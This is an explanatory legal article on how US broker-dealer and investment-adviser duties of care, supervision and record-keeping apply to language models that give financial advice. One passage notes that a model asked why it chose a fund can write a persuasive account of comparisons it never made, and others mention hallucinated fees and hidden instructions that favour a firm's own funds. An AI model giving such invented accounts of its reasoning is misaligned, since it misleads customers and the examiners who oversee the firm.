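# Supervisory Obligations When Language Models Give Regulated Financial Advice

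## Who is answerable when a language model gives financial advice?

In the United States, firms that give investment advice are legally required to fit it to the customer, supervise whoever or whatever produces it, and keep records of it. Lawmakers and regulators wrote these duties with human advisers in mind, but firms now let language models write some of the advice. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are systems trained on text that produce answers word by word. The law has no separate regime for advice written this way, and in most cases the firm that presents it to the customer is answerable for it. Responsibility is harder to assign when a company denies that it is giving advice or has never registered to give any.

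### The firms, the regulators and the duties

Most investment advice comes from broker-dealers and investment advisers. A broker-dealer trades securities for customers or for itself, and typically earns money when customers trade. An investment adviser is a firm or person that advises clients on securities for a fee, often a yearly percentage of the money under management. Many large companies are registered as both, so a customer can deal with the same person in both roles without noticing the change.

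The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees both broker-dealers and investment advisers. Broker-dealers also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body under the SEC. FINRA writes its own rules, and it examines and fines its member firms. It has no authority over a firm that is only an investment adviser. Small advisers (roughly, those managing less than $100 million) register with a state securities regulator instead of the SEC. The states also license the individuals who work at both kinds of firm, and they can bring their own fraud cases.

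The duties themselves fit in a line each:

- **Care:** the firm must understand the investment and the customer well enough to have a reasonable basis for its advice.
- **Supervision:** the firm must run a system reasonably designed to prevent and catch violations by the people and tools that work for it.
- **Record-keeping:** the firm must preserve its communications and the basis of its advice, so that an examiner can later reconstruct what it told the customer.

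An investment adviser's duty of care is part of its fiduciary duty under the Advisers Act of 1940, which also includes a duty of loyalty to the client. A broker-dealer's duty of care to retail customers comes from Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule that requires a recommendation to be in the customer's best interest.

None of this depends on what kind of tool wrote the words. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of the oversight report that the regulator issued in December 2025, describes its rules as "technologically neutral": they apply to generative AI as they apply to any other tool. On the advisers' side the position is the same, though partly by default. In 2023 the SEC proposed special rules for technologies that predict or steer investors' behaviour, and it withdrew them on June 12, 2025, after the industry had attacked them as unworkable. Stanley, the founder of the law firm Beach Street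 Legal, concluded in a 2025 guide for advisers that the old framework therefore still governs, and that the SEC will hold advisers to account for their recommendations, "hallucinated or not". (The framework really is old. Stanley points out that the record-keeping rule still names microfilm as a way to store records.)

The rules apply the same way whether or not a firm uses AI. When the SEC punished advisers for false claims about their use of AI, it relied on ordinary anti-fraud provisions, and Stanley remarks that it could have brought nearly identical cases over a Ouija board. By the same logic, a firm cannot transfer its duty to the company that sold it the model. The vendor may owe the firm something under their contract, but the firm must answer to the regulator, and "the model told me so" is not an acceptable answer. That phrase comes from Stanley's notes on a March 2025 SEC roundtable,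 which AI tools drafted and he edited, so it carries less weight than a rule or a ruling. But the point follows from the duty of care, because a firm that cannot explain a recommendation can hardly show that it had a reasonable basis for it.

### How a language model differs from a robo-adviser

Firms automated financial advice long before they had language models. A robo-adviser uses fixed algorithms to build and manage a portfolio based on a customer's answers to a questionnaire. Suppose the questionnaire has ten questions with five possible answers each, and the program adds up points for the answers and uses the total to pick one of eight portfolios. Customers can fill in the form in about 9.8 million ways, but the same answers always lead to the same portfolio. A compliance officer can read the rule in an afternoon and look for flaws in it.

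A language model has no such rule to inspect. At each step it gives a score to every word in its vocabulary (strictly, every word or piece of a word), in light of all the text so far. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one word at random in proportion to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If word *i* has the score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

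where *T*, the "temperature", is a setting that the operator usually controls. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring word and a high one spreads it out. Say that at the point where an answer turns one way or the other, the model gives "keep" a probability of 0.8 and "move" 0.2. Of a thousand customers who type exactly the same question, about two hundred will get an answer that sets off in the opposite direction from everyone else's. A temperature near zero removes most of that variation. It does nothing for the customer who words the same question differently, and it does not make the top-scoring word the right one.

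This procedure selects likely words, and a likely sentence can be false. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a fee that the fund does not charge or a withdrawal rule that is not in the customer's retirement plan. It may have the same tone as the true sentences around it.

The model also works from text that the customer never sees. The firm or its vendor places instructions before her question, and these may set the tone, forbid certain topics or favour certain products. Software often adds documents retrieved from the firm's files, such as a fund's fact sheet. Editing one line of the instructions, or leaving last year's fact sheet in the files, can change the advice without any change to the model.

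The model does change, because most firms rent it from a supplier. Origin, a personal finance company, sells a service called AI Advisor. Origin's *What LLMs does AI Advisor use*, last updated in October 2025, lists four outside models: Anthropic's Claude Opus for the core reasoning, OpenAI's GPT to run the tools, Google's Gemini for market data and Perplexity's Sonar Pro for retrieving information. A new version of any of these models could change what Origin's customers read, and Origin's tests of the old version would no longer describe the service.

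Some products combine the two technologies. Origin's *How We Built the First AI Financial Advisor with Full-Context Reasoning* describes a design in which the language model interprets the customer's situation and fixed modules do the arithmetic. This should prevent most calculation errors, but it doesn't prevent errors of interpretation, because the modules calculate with whatever inputs they receive. If the model misinterprets when the customer will need her money, the plan will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

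### One question, four arrangements

Suppose a 61-year-old customer has $240,000 in her employer's retirement plan and $6,000 in cash, and will retire in two years. She tells a brokerage's chatbot that she "can handle risk" and asks whether to move the plan money into a growth fund. Such a fund holds shares in companies whose earnings investors expect to rise fast, and its price tends to swing widely. Her cash comes to less than 3% of the savings she has mentioned. She has not said what she spends, whether she has debts or a pension, or whether she means to switch funds inside the plan or take the money out and invest it at the brokerage. A robo-adviser's form would have required her to give some of these facts, but a chatbot might answer without asking for them.

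If a language model tells an investor that a growth fund sounds like a good fit, who is answerable for that statement depends on who runs the model and what people or checks the statement passes through before it reaches the investor.

**A model that drafts for a human adviser.** The customer writes to her adviser, who asks a model for a draft and sends her the result. Anthropic launched Claude for Financial Advisors on September 14, 2026, as Rogers reported in *Anthropic's 'big deal' Claude for Financial Advisors feels the love* (2026). It includes ready-made workflows for follow-ups, updates to client records and compliance checks, according to Professional Adviser's *Anthropic rolls out Claude for US financial advisers* (2026). The brokerage network LPL had already agreed in February to build Claude tools for its 30,000 or more advisers. Peter Nolan, Anthropic's head of asset and wealth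 management, said "They own what they build" when describing plugins that firms can adapt for their advisers, according to ThinkAdvisor's *LPL expands partnership with Anthropic* (2026).

The adviser who sends the message and the firm that supervises the adviser are both answerable for it. Anthropic designs its products on that assumption. For a related set of finance agents, InvestmentNews' *Anthropic rolls out financial services agents* reports that users keep the authority to approve the work before it reaches a client. The practical weakness is that an adviser with sixty drafts to approve before lunch may not read the fortieth closely.

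**A firm's own customer-facing model.** The 61-year-old is in this situation, and the largest current example is Robinhood Agents. The brokerage opened it to all of its roughly 29 million customers in late September 2026 (Roberts, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026). The customer picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gives it instructions in plain English, which can be as simple as an order for $200 of Ford stock or as open-ended as a strategy of looking for opportunities overnight. Robinhood gives the agent its own trading account, lets the customer cap the size of its trades, and offers a setting that makes the agent ask before it executes anything.

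Robinhood says that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that a customer who acts on an agent's suggestion is in the same position as one who asked the internet or a friend. Roberts thinks it is unclear who would be liable if something went wrong. Robinhood's comparison is reasonable for the Ford order, where the customer has already decided and the agent only carries out the decision. It is much weaker for a customer who asks what she should do with her retirement savings, because a friend does not usually run the brokerage, select the models on offer or earn money from the trade. Regulation Best Interest applies only if the answer is a "recommendation", a communication that a customer would reasonably take as a suggestion to act or not to act. But even if the answer is not a recommendation, Robinhood is still a broker-dealer, and FINRA says that a member's use of generative AI may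 also fall under its rules on supervision, communications, record-keeping and fair dealing.

Origin is the clearest case here of a registered adviser whose service is the model. It states that it offers its advisory services through Origin Investment Advisory LLC, which is registered with the SEC, and that AI Advisor provides personalised financial advice. The company therefore owes its clients a fiduciary duty for what the model writes, and it cannot blame a human adviser for missing a mistake. Registration does not mean that the SEC has tested or approved the model. Origin reports that the system scores above 95% on Kaplan's exam for financial planners, but its disclaimer warns that such scores may not represent actual clients' results.

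The main argument for a service of this kind is that it costs less than a human adviser. Kitces and Henry-Moreland (2026), in *Origin's new low-fee AI 'robo-planner' (that still won't threaten human advisors)*, put the price of comprehensive planning by a human at no less than $2,500 to $3,000 a year, with many advisers charging a minimum of $10,000 or more. For the 61-year-old, that is between 1% and 4% of her savings every year. If she cannot or will not pay it, her alternative to a model may be no advice.

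**A general-purpose chatbot from an unregistered company.** In May 2026 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users in the United States link their financial accounts, starting with its Pro plan and adding the cheaper Plus plan in June. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), the chatbot can then read balances, transactions, investments and debts at more than 12,000 institutions, but it cannot change anything in the accounts. OpenAI says ChatGPT is "not a replacement for professional financial advice". More than 50 finance professionals helped the company evaluate the chatbot's answers, and the default model scored 79 out of 100 on the resulting benchmark.

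If the 61-year-old puts her question to ChatGPT, no registered firm is answerable for the reply. She has no firm that owes her care under the securities laws, no supervisor who must oversee the answers, and no examiner who can demand the record. Contract, privacy and consumer-protection law still apply to OpenAI, so Shannon Reid, the president of the adviser network Osaic, went too far when she called ChatGPT a "totally unregulated AI tool" in an interview (Cohen, 2026, *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT*). Osaic's advisers also compete for the same customers. Whether a company that tailors its answers to a customer's linked accounts ought to register as an adviser is a separate legal question, which a disclaimer may not settle.

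Claude is used in all four arrangements. It drafts for advisers, is among the options Robinhood offers, and does the core reasoning in Origin's published design. Cohen reports that consumers have also been able to link their bank accounts directly to it since November 2026. The 61-year-old could receive the same sentence from Claude through each arrangement and have a different claim each time, because a firm's duties arise from its relationship with her.

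Some arrangements are mixed, such as when the trading platforms eToro, Public and Coinbase let customers connect their own agents. The platform then carries out orders from a model it neither chose nor instructed. Charles Schwab, by contrast, blocks rogue agents from client accounts, according to its chief executive.

### How many firms and customers use them

A quarter of FINRA's member firms have told it they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). The figure covers any use, so it does not measure the share of brokerages where a model advises customers. A year earlier, FINRA had found that the most common use among its members was summarising documents and extracting information from them. The figure also counts firms rather than customers, so a two-person office has the same weight as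 Robinhood.

More firms worry about AI than use it. *Why AI has eclipsed cyberattacks as firms' top compliance problem* (Sagalow, 2026) reports a survey in which 85% of responding firms named AI as a top compliance priority, while 37% named cybersecurity.

Before the September launch, some 150,000 Robinhood customers, about one in two hundred, had opened accounts for agents through an earlier and more technical version of the tool. Agents of various kinds were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day, or around 200 times for each of those accounts, so the count probably includes requests for data as well as trades. By comparison, OpenAI says that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT questions about money. Many of those questions must be about everyday budgeting rather than investments. Still, a person in the 61-year-old's position seems more likely to ask a general-purpose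 chatbot than any model that a registered firm has a duty to supervise.

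## When does a chatbot's answer count as regulated advice?

In US law, the test depends on who runs the chatbot. If a broker-dealer runs it, Regulation Best Interest applies only when an answer is a recommendation. If anyone else runs it, the test is whether the company's business meets the Advisers Act's definition of an investment adviser. A company that meets the definition normally has to register, whatever it calls itself.

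### What makes a broker's message a recommendation

The SEC has never defined "recommendation" for this purpose. When it adopted Regulation Best Interest, it pointed to existing interpretations instead, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *What Regulation Best Interest Means for Retail Broker-Dealers*. The most detailed of these for online services is *Notice to Members 01-23* (2001), which FINRA's predecessor, NASD, wrote when e-mail and pop-up windows were still new to brokers.

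The test for whether a message is a recommendation is objective. It depends on how a customer would reasonably view the message, given its content, context and presentation, and the broker's intention is not decisive. NASD singled out whether the message is a "call to action", meaning a suggestion that the customer trade, and how closely the broker tailors it to one customer or a targeted group. Closer tailoring makes a message more likely to be a recommendation. NASD declined to set a bright-line rule and said that no single factor is decisive.

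Its examples are more useful than its principles. A broker can offer a library of research reports, some with "buy" ratings, without recommending anything. It can also offer a search tool that customers direct themselves, provided the tool doesn't favour securities that the broker trades in or has rated a "buy". But a broker makes a recommendation if it e-mails customers urging them to buy technology stocks from a list, or if its software studies a customer's online activity and then sends her a suggestion for a specific trade. It also makes one if it offers a portfolio tool that takes in a customer's age, finances and risk tolerance and returns a list of securities to buy or sell. A brokerage chatbot answering a question about retirement savings does much the same thing as that portfolio tool.

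Education falls outside the test. A broker may explain diversification, describe the features of an employer's retirement plan or show how share funds have performed against bond funds, as long as it does not suggest a particular investment. In 2001 NASD also excluded a suggested mix of asset classes from the test, such as 60% shares, 20% bonds and 20% cash, if no list of securities came with it.

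Regulation Best Interest covers recommendations about investment strategies and the choice of account, as well as individual trades. Lee (2021), then an SEC commissioner, noted that urging a customer to take up day trading is a recommendation even if the broker names no security. A chatbot that tells a customer to put most of her savings into shares could therefore be making a recommendation even if it names no fund.

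### Why conversation strains the test

NASD was mostly considering single messages. An endnote says that several steps, each harmless alone, may add up to a recommendation, which is the normal case in a conversation. *Between the Lines* (Li, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the asset manager BlackRock, describes how a customer may start by asking what exchange-traded funds are and receive personal guidance some questions later. In some conversations, the risk rises step by step until the model plainly recommends something. In others, no single message would set off a filter, and the messages amount to advice only when read together. The researchers found this second kind substantially harder for software to detect.

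In a chat, unlike in a questionnaire where the firm chooses the questions, the customer may also mention facts nobody asked for, such as her age, divorce and savings. Those facts can shape every later answer. An answer that reads like a general remark ("many people near retirement hold...") can be one the model would not have given to a 30-year-old. The model can therefore tailor its answers to the customer without anyone at the firm having decided that it should.

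Because the model's answers vary at random, the same question may get a short explanation one time and a recommendation the next. A brokerage therefore can't rely on classifying its chatbot once, before launch. It has to either assume that any conversation about investments may contain a recommendation or prevent the chatbot from discussing them.

NASD said that a broker cannot disclaim its duty where a customer would reasonably see its message as a recommendation, though a disclaimer can help clarify that general information is general. A note that the author has not considered the reader's circumstances is true under a research report, but it would be false under a chatbot's answer that mentions the reader's age and retirement date.

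### Six questions from a 61-year-old

Suppose the customer with $240,000 in her employer's plan first asks the brokerage's chatbot what a growth fund is, and it explains. She then asks how much such funds can lose in a bad year, and it gives past figures for growth funds and bond funds. Both answers are education, since they give general information that she could also find in a library book.

She then says that she is 61, will retire in two years and "can handle risk", and asks how people in that position invest. The chatbot replies that people comfortable with risk often keep about 60% in shares. The brokerage's lawyer would argue, reasonably, that this is a general asset mix of the kind NASD left outside the rule. A lawyer for the SEC could also reasonably argue that the chatbot tailored the mix to her and that an asset mix is an investment strategy.

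Her fourth question is which funds on the platform would cover the share part, and the chatbot lists three growth funds with their fees. This is probably the point at which it makes a recommendation. NASD said that nearly the same sequence, a suggested change of mix followed by a list of securities to achieve it, "could be" a recommendation. The brokerage can still argue that she asked for the list and that, if the chatbot searched every fund on the platform and ranked the results by fee, it acted much like the search tool that customers direct themselves. But that defence depends on facts she can't see, such as whether the brokerage's hidden instructions to the model favour certain funds.

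She asks whether she should move her plan money, and the chatbot tells her that a growth fund sounds like a good fit. Few lawyers would want to defend this as education. Although "sounds like" is soft wording, she asked what to do and the answer favored one option. An explicit suggestion to leave the money where it is would also count as advice.

Finally she asks how to do it, and the chatbot shows her a button that starts a transfer from the plan to a new account at the brokerage. That is probably a recommendation about the account as well as the fund. The brokerage could argue that it was only carrying out her order, which would be a good defense if she had decided before talking to the chatbot.

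The exact point at which an answer becomes a recommendation matters to a brokerage because that is when its duty attaches. In the release accompanying *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), the SEC required brokers to act in the customer's best interest when they make a recommendation, but imposed no duty to monitor her account afterwards. An adviser's fiduciary duty, however, generally covers the entire relationship, so Origin, as a registered adviser, has little to gain from arguing over which of its answers were recommendations.

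### Who is an investment adviser?

Under the Advisers Act, an investment adviser is a person (which includes a company) who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about the value of securities or about buying and selling them. The definition has three parts: compensation, a business, and advice about securities. The SEC's staff set out a broad reading of each in 1987, in Release IA-1092:

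- **Compensation** is any economic benefit. It need not be a separate fee for advice.
- **Business** doesn't mean main business. It is enough that the person claims to be an adviser, charges an identifiable sum for advice, or gives specific advice more than rarely.
- **Advice about securities** includes general advice, such as whether to hold shares rather than other assets. Help with a household budget or a credit card debt falls outside it.

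Courts may not accept all of this. In *SEC v. Amah*, the defendant had received no direct payment from the investors the SEC accused him of defrauding. The agency argued that an expectation of future payment, together with payments from other investors, was enough. A federal appeals court set aside the Advisers Act ruling against him because the trial court had adopted the SEC's reading without independently judging whether it was correct, according to National Law Review's *Second Circuit Applies Loper Bright to Reject Reliance on SEC Definition* (2026). The appeals court did not say the reading was wrong, but the SEC can no longer count on deference if it applies an old definition to a new kind of company.

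The Act also excludes a broker-dealer from its definition of an adviser if its advice is only incidental to its trading business and it receives no special payment for the advice. This exclusion is why the brokerage's chatbot falls under Regulation Best Interest, although *Generative AI and the Future of Financial Advice Regulation* points out that many of the services brokers now offer overlap with those of advisers.

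The publisher exclusion matters most for chatbots. It covers genuine newspapers, magazines and financial publications "of general and regular circulation", and the leading case on it is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm after he was convicted of offences that included misappropriating a client's money. He kept publishing investment newsletters, and the SEC sued to stop him. The Supreme Court ruled for Lowe, reasoning that Congress had meant to regulate personal advisory relationships and that his newsletters gave every subscriber the same impersonal commentary. Three justices thought he was an adviser but agreed with the result because stopping him from publishing would violate the First Amendment.

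In *Lingley v. Seeking Alpha, Inc* (2024), two paying subscribers sued the stock analysis site Seeking Alpha in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. They argued that the site was an unregistered adviser, that its contracts were therefore void, and that it owed its subscribers their fees back. The court dismissed the case, although one feature let subscribers compare investments according to their own styles or preferences. According to Greenberg Traurig's *No Need for Seeking Alpha to Seek Registration*, the court rejected a narrow reading of the publisher's exclusion and held that a site which updates its articles when news breaks still publishes regularly. But a publication should not consist of personal communications, mislead its readers, or tout securities in which the publisher has an interest. Katten's *Judge Dismisses Case Against Seeking Alpha* says the ruling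 offers some reassurance to paid services with customisable features, but warns sellers of model portfolios to be careful.

### Are the makers of ChatGPT and Claude advisers?

The case that OpenAI is an adviser has become stronger during 2026. By early December, according to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, the company had opened its account-linking feature to free as well as paying users. A user can ask how her portfolio is allocated and follow daily changes in her shares and funds. ChatGPT can also store "financial memories", such as a savings goal or a debt to her parents, and use them in later conversations. At launch, OpenAI advertised the result as "more personal and complete" guidance. Many users pay for a subscription. If one of them asks whether to sell a fund that ChatGPT can see in her account, and it tells her to sell, it has given her specific advice about a security.

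On its help page, OpenAI describes ChatGPT's answers as informational and states that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary, a registered investment adviser or a broker-dealer. It can also argue that subscribers pay for a general assistant that writes code and plans holidays too, so no identifiable part of the price is for investment advice. Free users pay nothing, and after *Amah* it is uncertain whether other people's subscriptions would count as compensation for advising free users. OpenAI can also invoke *Lowe*.

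The argument from *Lowe* looks like the weakest of these. ChatGPT bases each answer on one user's balances and shows it only to her. That is close to the personal communication the Supreme Court distinguished from a newsletter, and much less like a site that lets subscribers sort its analyses. OpenAI's never claiming to be an adviser doesn't help much either, because under the SEC staff's 1987 interpretation, a company that regularly gives specific advice is in the advice business. OpenAI's best argument is probably that securities are a small part of what it does and that the user decides what to ask. A court could accept that argument for the general-purpose chatbot but reject it for a feature built around people's investments.

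Anthropic's Claude Personal Finance, which began rolling out in November 2026, analyses up to two years of a subscriber's transactions but cannot move or invest money (Keverenge, *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*, 2026). Unlike ChatGPT, it has no access to investment holdings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers*, 2026). It is therefore less likely than ChatGPT to give advice about a particular security, though a user can still type in what she owns.

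Anthropic's contract went further than OpenAI's disclaimer. Its *Consumer Terms of Service*, in the version effective in October 2025, forbade users to rely on Claude to buy or sell securities or to get advice about them. That clause may no longer be in force. *Prohibition on Financial Advice and Securities Reliance*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, lists it as removed on March 9, 2026. The October version also capped Anthropic's liability at the greater of $100 or six months of the user's payments, to the extent the law allows. That cap may matter more than the disclaimer to someone deciding what to do with $240,000. But neither clause could take Anthropic outside the Advisers Act if its conduct met the Act's definition of an investment adviser.

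The SEC has not said which side is right. In February 2026 Brian Daly, director of its Division of Investment Management, described a hypothetical fund whose AI agent answers investors' questions about its fees and strategy. He said it was an open question whether such a model would "require registration as an investment adviser", but called questions like this solvable, according to Tunstall (2026), in *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation And Industry Dialogue*. SEC Chairman Atkins (2026), in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, held firms responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy, but this does little to settle the status of chatbot makers that say they aren't that kind of firm.

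Foster and Sherman (2026), with several other House Democrats, wrote to SEC Chair Atkins on June 23 to ask when an AI agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or an adviser. They wrote that AI developers had so far operated largely outside securities regulation, and requested answers by July 31. A blogger had found no public reply by August 13 (elmerdata.ai (2026), in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*). In October the SEC's investment management director told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). No court or state regulator appears to have settled the question either.

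The nearest hint is an April 2026 SEC staff statement on when software that helps users prepare their own trades in crypto securities needs a broker's registration (National Law Review's *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Covered User Interfaces*, 2026). The way such software ranks or describes the options for carrying out a trade can create a risk of being a broker, according to Mondaq's *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Crypto User Interfaces*. The statement lapses after five years and doesn't deal with chatbots, but it suggests that "the user decides" may not be a complete answer when software arranges the choices.

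### Advisers that work only through software

A company that accepts that it is an adviser has to decide whether to register with the states or the SEC. A service that only answers questions may manage no money, in which case it would count as a small adviser and register with the states, however many clients it has. The SEC's internet adviser exemption lets such a company register with the SEC instead. This exempts the company only from the bar on SEC registration, so it still owes its clients a full fiduciary duty.

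The SEC tightened the conditions for its internet adviser exemption in March 2024, and advisers have had to meet them since March 31, 2025. An adviser must advise all of its clients exclusively through a working website, app or similar platform, and must use it to advise more than one client on a continuing basis. (The old rule allowed up to 14 clients a year to be advised by other means.) The adviser's software must generate the advice from personal information that each client supplies through the platform. The adviser must also declare on its registration form that it qualifies, and keep records that prove it.

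A language model that interviews clients and answers them fits this description fairly well, but the word "exclusively" limits what human staff can do. They may help a client use the app, but if a human planner takes over the hard cases, or expands on the model's answer by telephone, the company no longer qualifies and needs another basis for registering with the SEC. A planner who rewrites answers before clients see them would probably endanger the exemption as well, because the advice would be partly the planner's.

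## What standard must the advice meet?

Advice from a broker-dealer or an investment adviser must be in the customer's best interest, and the firm must have a reasonable basis for believing so when it gives the advice. The standard therefore covers how the firm arrived at the advice as well as what it told the customer. A firm that recommends a fund without finding out how much the customer can afford to lose fails the standard even if the fund later doubles. Sensible advice from a language model can also fail if nobody at the firm can show what it was based on.

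### What a broker-dealer must do

Regulation Best Interest consists of four obligations: disclosure, care, conflict of interest and compliance. A broker-dealer has to meet all of them, so it can break the rule even when the customer got good advice.

Under the disclosure obligation in the SEC's rule, the firm must tell the customer certain facts in writing, before or at the time of the recommendation. These include its role as a broker, the customer's costs, any limits it places on the products it may recommend, and any conflicts of interest behind the recommendation. A chatbot can show all this on the same screen as its answer. But if the model writes the disclosure itself, it may get a fee wrong, so it is safer for ordinary software to insert text the firm has already checked.

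The care obligation has three parts. First, the firm must understand the risks, rewards and costs of what it recommends well enough to believe that the recommendation could suit at least some retail customers. According to the SEC's 2023 *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations, a human broker must also understand the product personally and cannot simply rely on the firm's approval. (Staff bulletins have no legal force, but they are a good guide to what an examiner will ask.) A broker therefore falls short if she forwards a model's draft about a fund she has never looked into, even if the draft is good.

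When a chatbot answers customers directly, there is no such broker, and the duty falls on the firm alone. The model's ability to describe the fund accurately probably doesn't satisfy that duty, because the rule binds broker-dealers and the people who work for them, and a model is neither. Someone at the firm needs to have studied every product the chatbot may recommend. Since a general-purpose model can name thousands of funds, the firm in practice has to confine it to a list that its employees have reviewed. SEC staff also expect "heightened scrutiny" of complex or risky products, such as leveraged funds and crypto securities, and a cautious firm might leave those off the list.

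The care obligation also requires a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation is in the best interest of the particular customer, given her investment profile. The profile includes her age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk. It also includes anything else she discloses in connection with the recommendation, which matters more in a chat than on a form. If a customer mentions in passing that her husband is ill, his illness may change how much cash she needs, and the firm can't ignore it just because it didn't ask.

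The SEC's staff think a firm that can't obtain a fact it needs should generally decline to recommend anything until it has that fact. If the firm decides that a normal part of the profile is irrelevant, it should consider writing down why.

The firm must always consider cost, including the cost of getting out of an investment later, but it need not recommend the cheapest option. The staff also expect it to compare the alternatives it could reasonably offer. It should start early, with a broad range of investments, and narrow them to fit the customer. Comparing two share classes of the same fund is unlikely to be enough, and a comparison made after the firm has chosen is too late. In January 2022 the SEC settled a case against an adviser, O.N. Investment Management, over such a failure. The adviser had bought clients money market funds that generally brought revenue to itself or an affiliate,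 without considering cheaper ones that were readily available.

Such a comparison is easy to fake with a language model, even unintentionally. If an examiner asks the model why it chose a fund, it can write a persuasive paragraph about three others it supposedly rejected. It generates that paragraph one likely word at a time, so the paragraph doesn't show that the model compared the funds before choosing. Reasoning that the model writes out before its answer is better evidence, though it may not accurately reflect what decided the answer. The firm would have more persuasive evidence if it could show a list of eligible funds and their fees that ordinary software gave the model before it replied.

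The last part of the care obligation requires that a series of recommended trades not be excessive when taken together, even if each looks fine on its own. Suppose an AI agent recommends replacing everything in an account once a week, and each replacement loses 0.2% to the gap between buying and selling prices. The customer would lose about 10% of her money in a year. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh cannot detect this, so the firm has to give it the account's history or monitor the trades as a whole some other way.

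The compliance obligation requires a firm to have written policies and procedures reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the whole rule. A firm that launches a chatbot without extending those procedures to cover it may be in breach before the chatbot gives any bad advice.

### When the model favours the firm's own funds

The conflict of interest obligation is strictest about incentives that could sway individual employees. A firm must have policies to identify all conflicts and at least disclose them. If a conflict gives an employee a reason to put their own or the firm's interest ahead of the customer's, such as a bonus for selling a certain fund, the firm must also mitigate it. The firm must eliminate sales contests and quotas that are based on sales of particular securities over a limited period.

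Suppose a brokerage adds a line to the model's hidden instructions telling it to prefer the brokerage's own funds. The duty to mitigate covers incentives for a "natural person", which a chatbot is not, so the firm could argue that it only has to disclose the line. I would be surprised if that argument succeeded, because the care obligation separately forbids a recommendation that places the firm's interest ahead of the customer's. If the firm restricts the menu to its own products, it must also prevent the restriction from producing such recommendations. The SEC's staff add that even the best option on a limited menu may not be good enough for a particular customer, in which case the firm should recommend nothing from it.

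The firm needs to show that it could have defended the recommendation without the extra line. One way to check is to ask the model the same questions with and without the line. If adding it changes the recommendation from a fund charging 0.05% a year to one charging 0.75%, the fees on $240,000 rise by $1,680 a year, and the firm needs a reason for the change.

Steering can also be accidental. If most of the documents the software retrieves are fact sheets for the firm's own funds, the model will probably recommend those funds more often. The rule defines a conflict as an interest that might incline a broker "consciously or unconsciously" toward a recommendation that isn't disinterested, so lack of intent is not a defence.

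### Where the suitability rule still applies

FINRA's older suitability rule, Rule 2111, requires a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is suitable for the customer. It no longer covers recommendations that fall under Regulation Best Interest, according to FINRA's *2111. Suitability*. FINRA explained in the Federal Register (2020) that a broker-dealer meeting the best interest standard necessarily meets the suitability standard, and that applying both would only cause confusion.

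Regulation Best Interest protects people who use a recommendation mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Rule 2111's suitability standard still applies to advice given to businesses, charities and other institutions. If the treasurer of a small company asks a brokerage's chatbot where to put $300,000 of spare cash, the answer has to be suitable but needn't meet the best interest standard. An institutional investor can release the broker from tailoring advice to it if it meets the rule's conditions, including stating that it is exercising independent judgment. A single statement can cover all its trades.

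### The adviser's duties of care and loyalty

Investment advisers have no equivalent rule. Some commenters asked for one, but the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) kept to broad principles, which the agency enforces through the anti-fraud provisions of the Advisers Act. The duty of care requires advice in the client's best interest, based on the client's objectives. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser to eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

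At the moment of advice, the two standards ask for much the same thing. The SEC's staff say they generally yield "substantially similar" results for retail investors, and Sidley's *SEC Publishes Additional Interpretive Guidance on Reg BI* (2023) reads the staff as saying that a firm can neither waive its duty of care nor transfer it. In practice the differences show up elsewhere:

- **After the advice.** Only the adviser's duty normally continues between one piece of advice and the next. Suppose a client tells Origin's chatbot in March that she will work until 65, and in June that she has lost her job. If she has engaged Origin for continuing advice, it has to reconsider what it told her in March.
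- **Consent to conflicts.** An adviser whose model favours certain funds has to explain that clearly enough for the client to agree to it. A notice that the service "uses AI" would tell her nothing about the conflict. Even her consent does not permit advice that is against her interest.
- **Fault.** The SEC can prove some breaches of fiduciary duty by showing negligence, without showing that the adviser meant to deceive anyone. This matters for hallucinations, which nobody intends.

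Proskauer's *Risk #3* (2026), which the law firm wrote for private fund advisers, predicts that SEC examiners will ask whether the adviser understood, tested and supervised an AI tool, and says that staff should be able to offer more than "the model likes this stock". It also expects conflicts in AI tools to get less attention than they would have under the SEC's withdrawn 2023 proposal. Advisers still have reason to watch for conflicts, because RegEd's *Securities Regulatory Roundup* (2026) reports that the SEC published a risk alert about advisers' economic conflicts of interest on June 9, 2026.

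### What regulators asked of robo-advisers

The most detailed official discussions of automated advice predate ChatGPT. FINRA published its *Report on Digital Investment Advice* in March 2016, and the SEC's staff published guidance for robo-advisers in February 2017. Neither created new law. Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017) reprints both. FINRA's report is still relevant to retail advice because it relied on the suitability rule's investment profile, which reappears almost word for word in Regulation Best Interest.

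FINRA and SEC staff both worried that robo-advisers collected too little information about their customers. The tools that FINRA reviewed used questionnaires with four to twelve questions. SEC staff noted that some questionnaires didn't let clients add context or firms ask follow-up questions. FINRA wanted firms to assess a customer's capacity for risk, meaning the loss she can absorb, as well as her willingness to take it. It also wanted them to consider whether she would do better to save or pay off debt than to invest.

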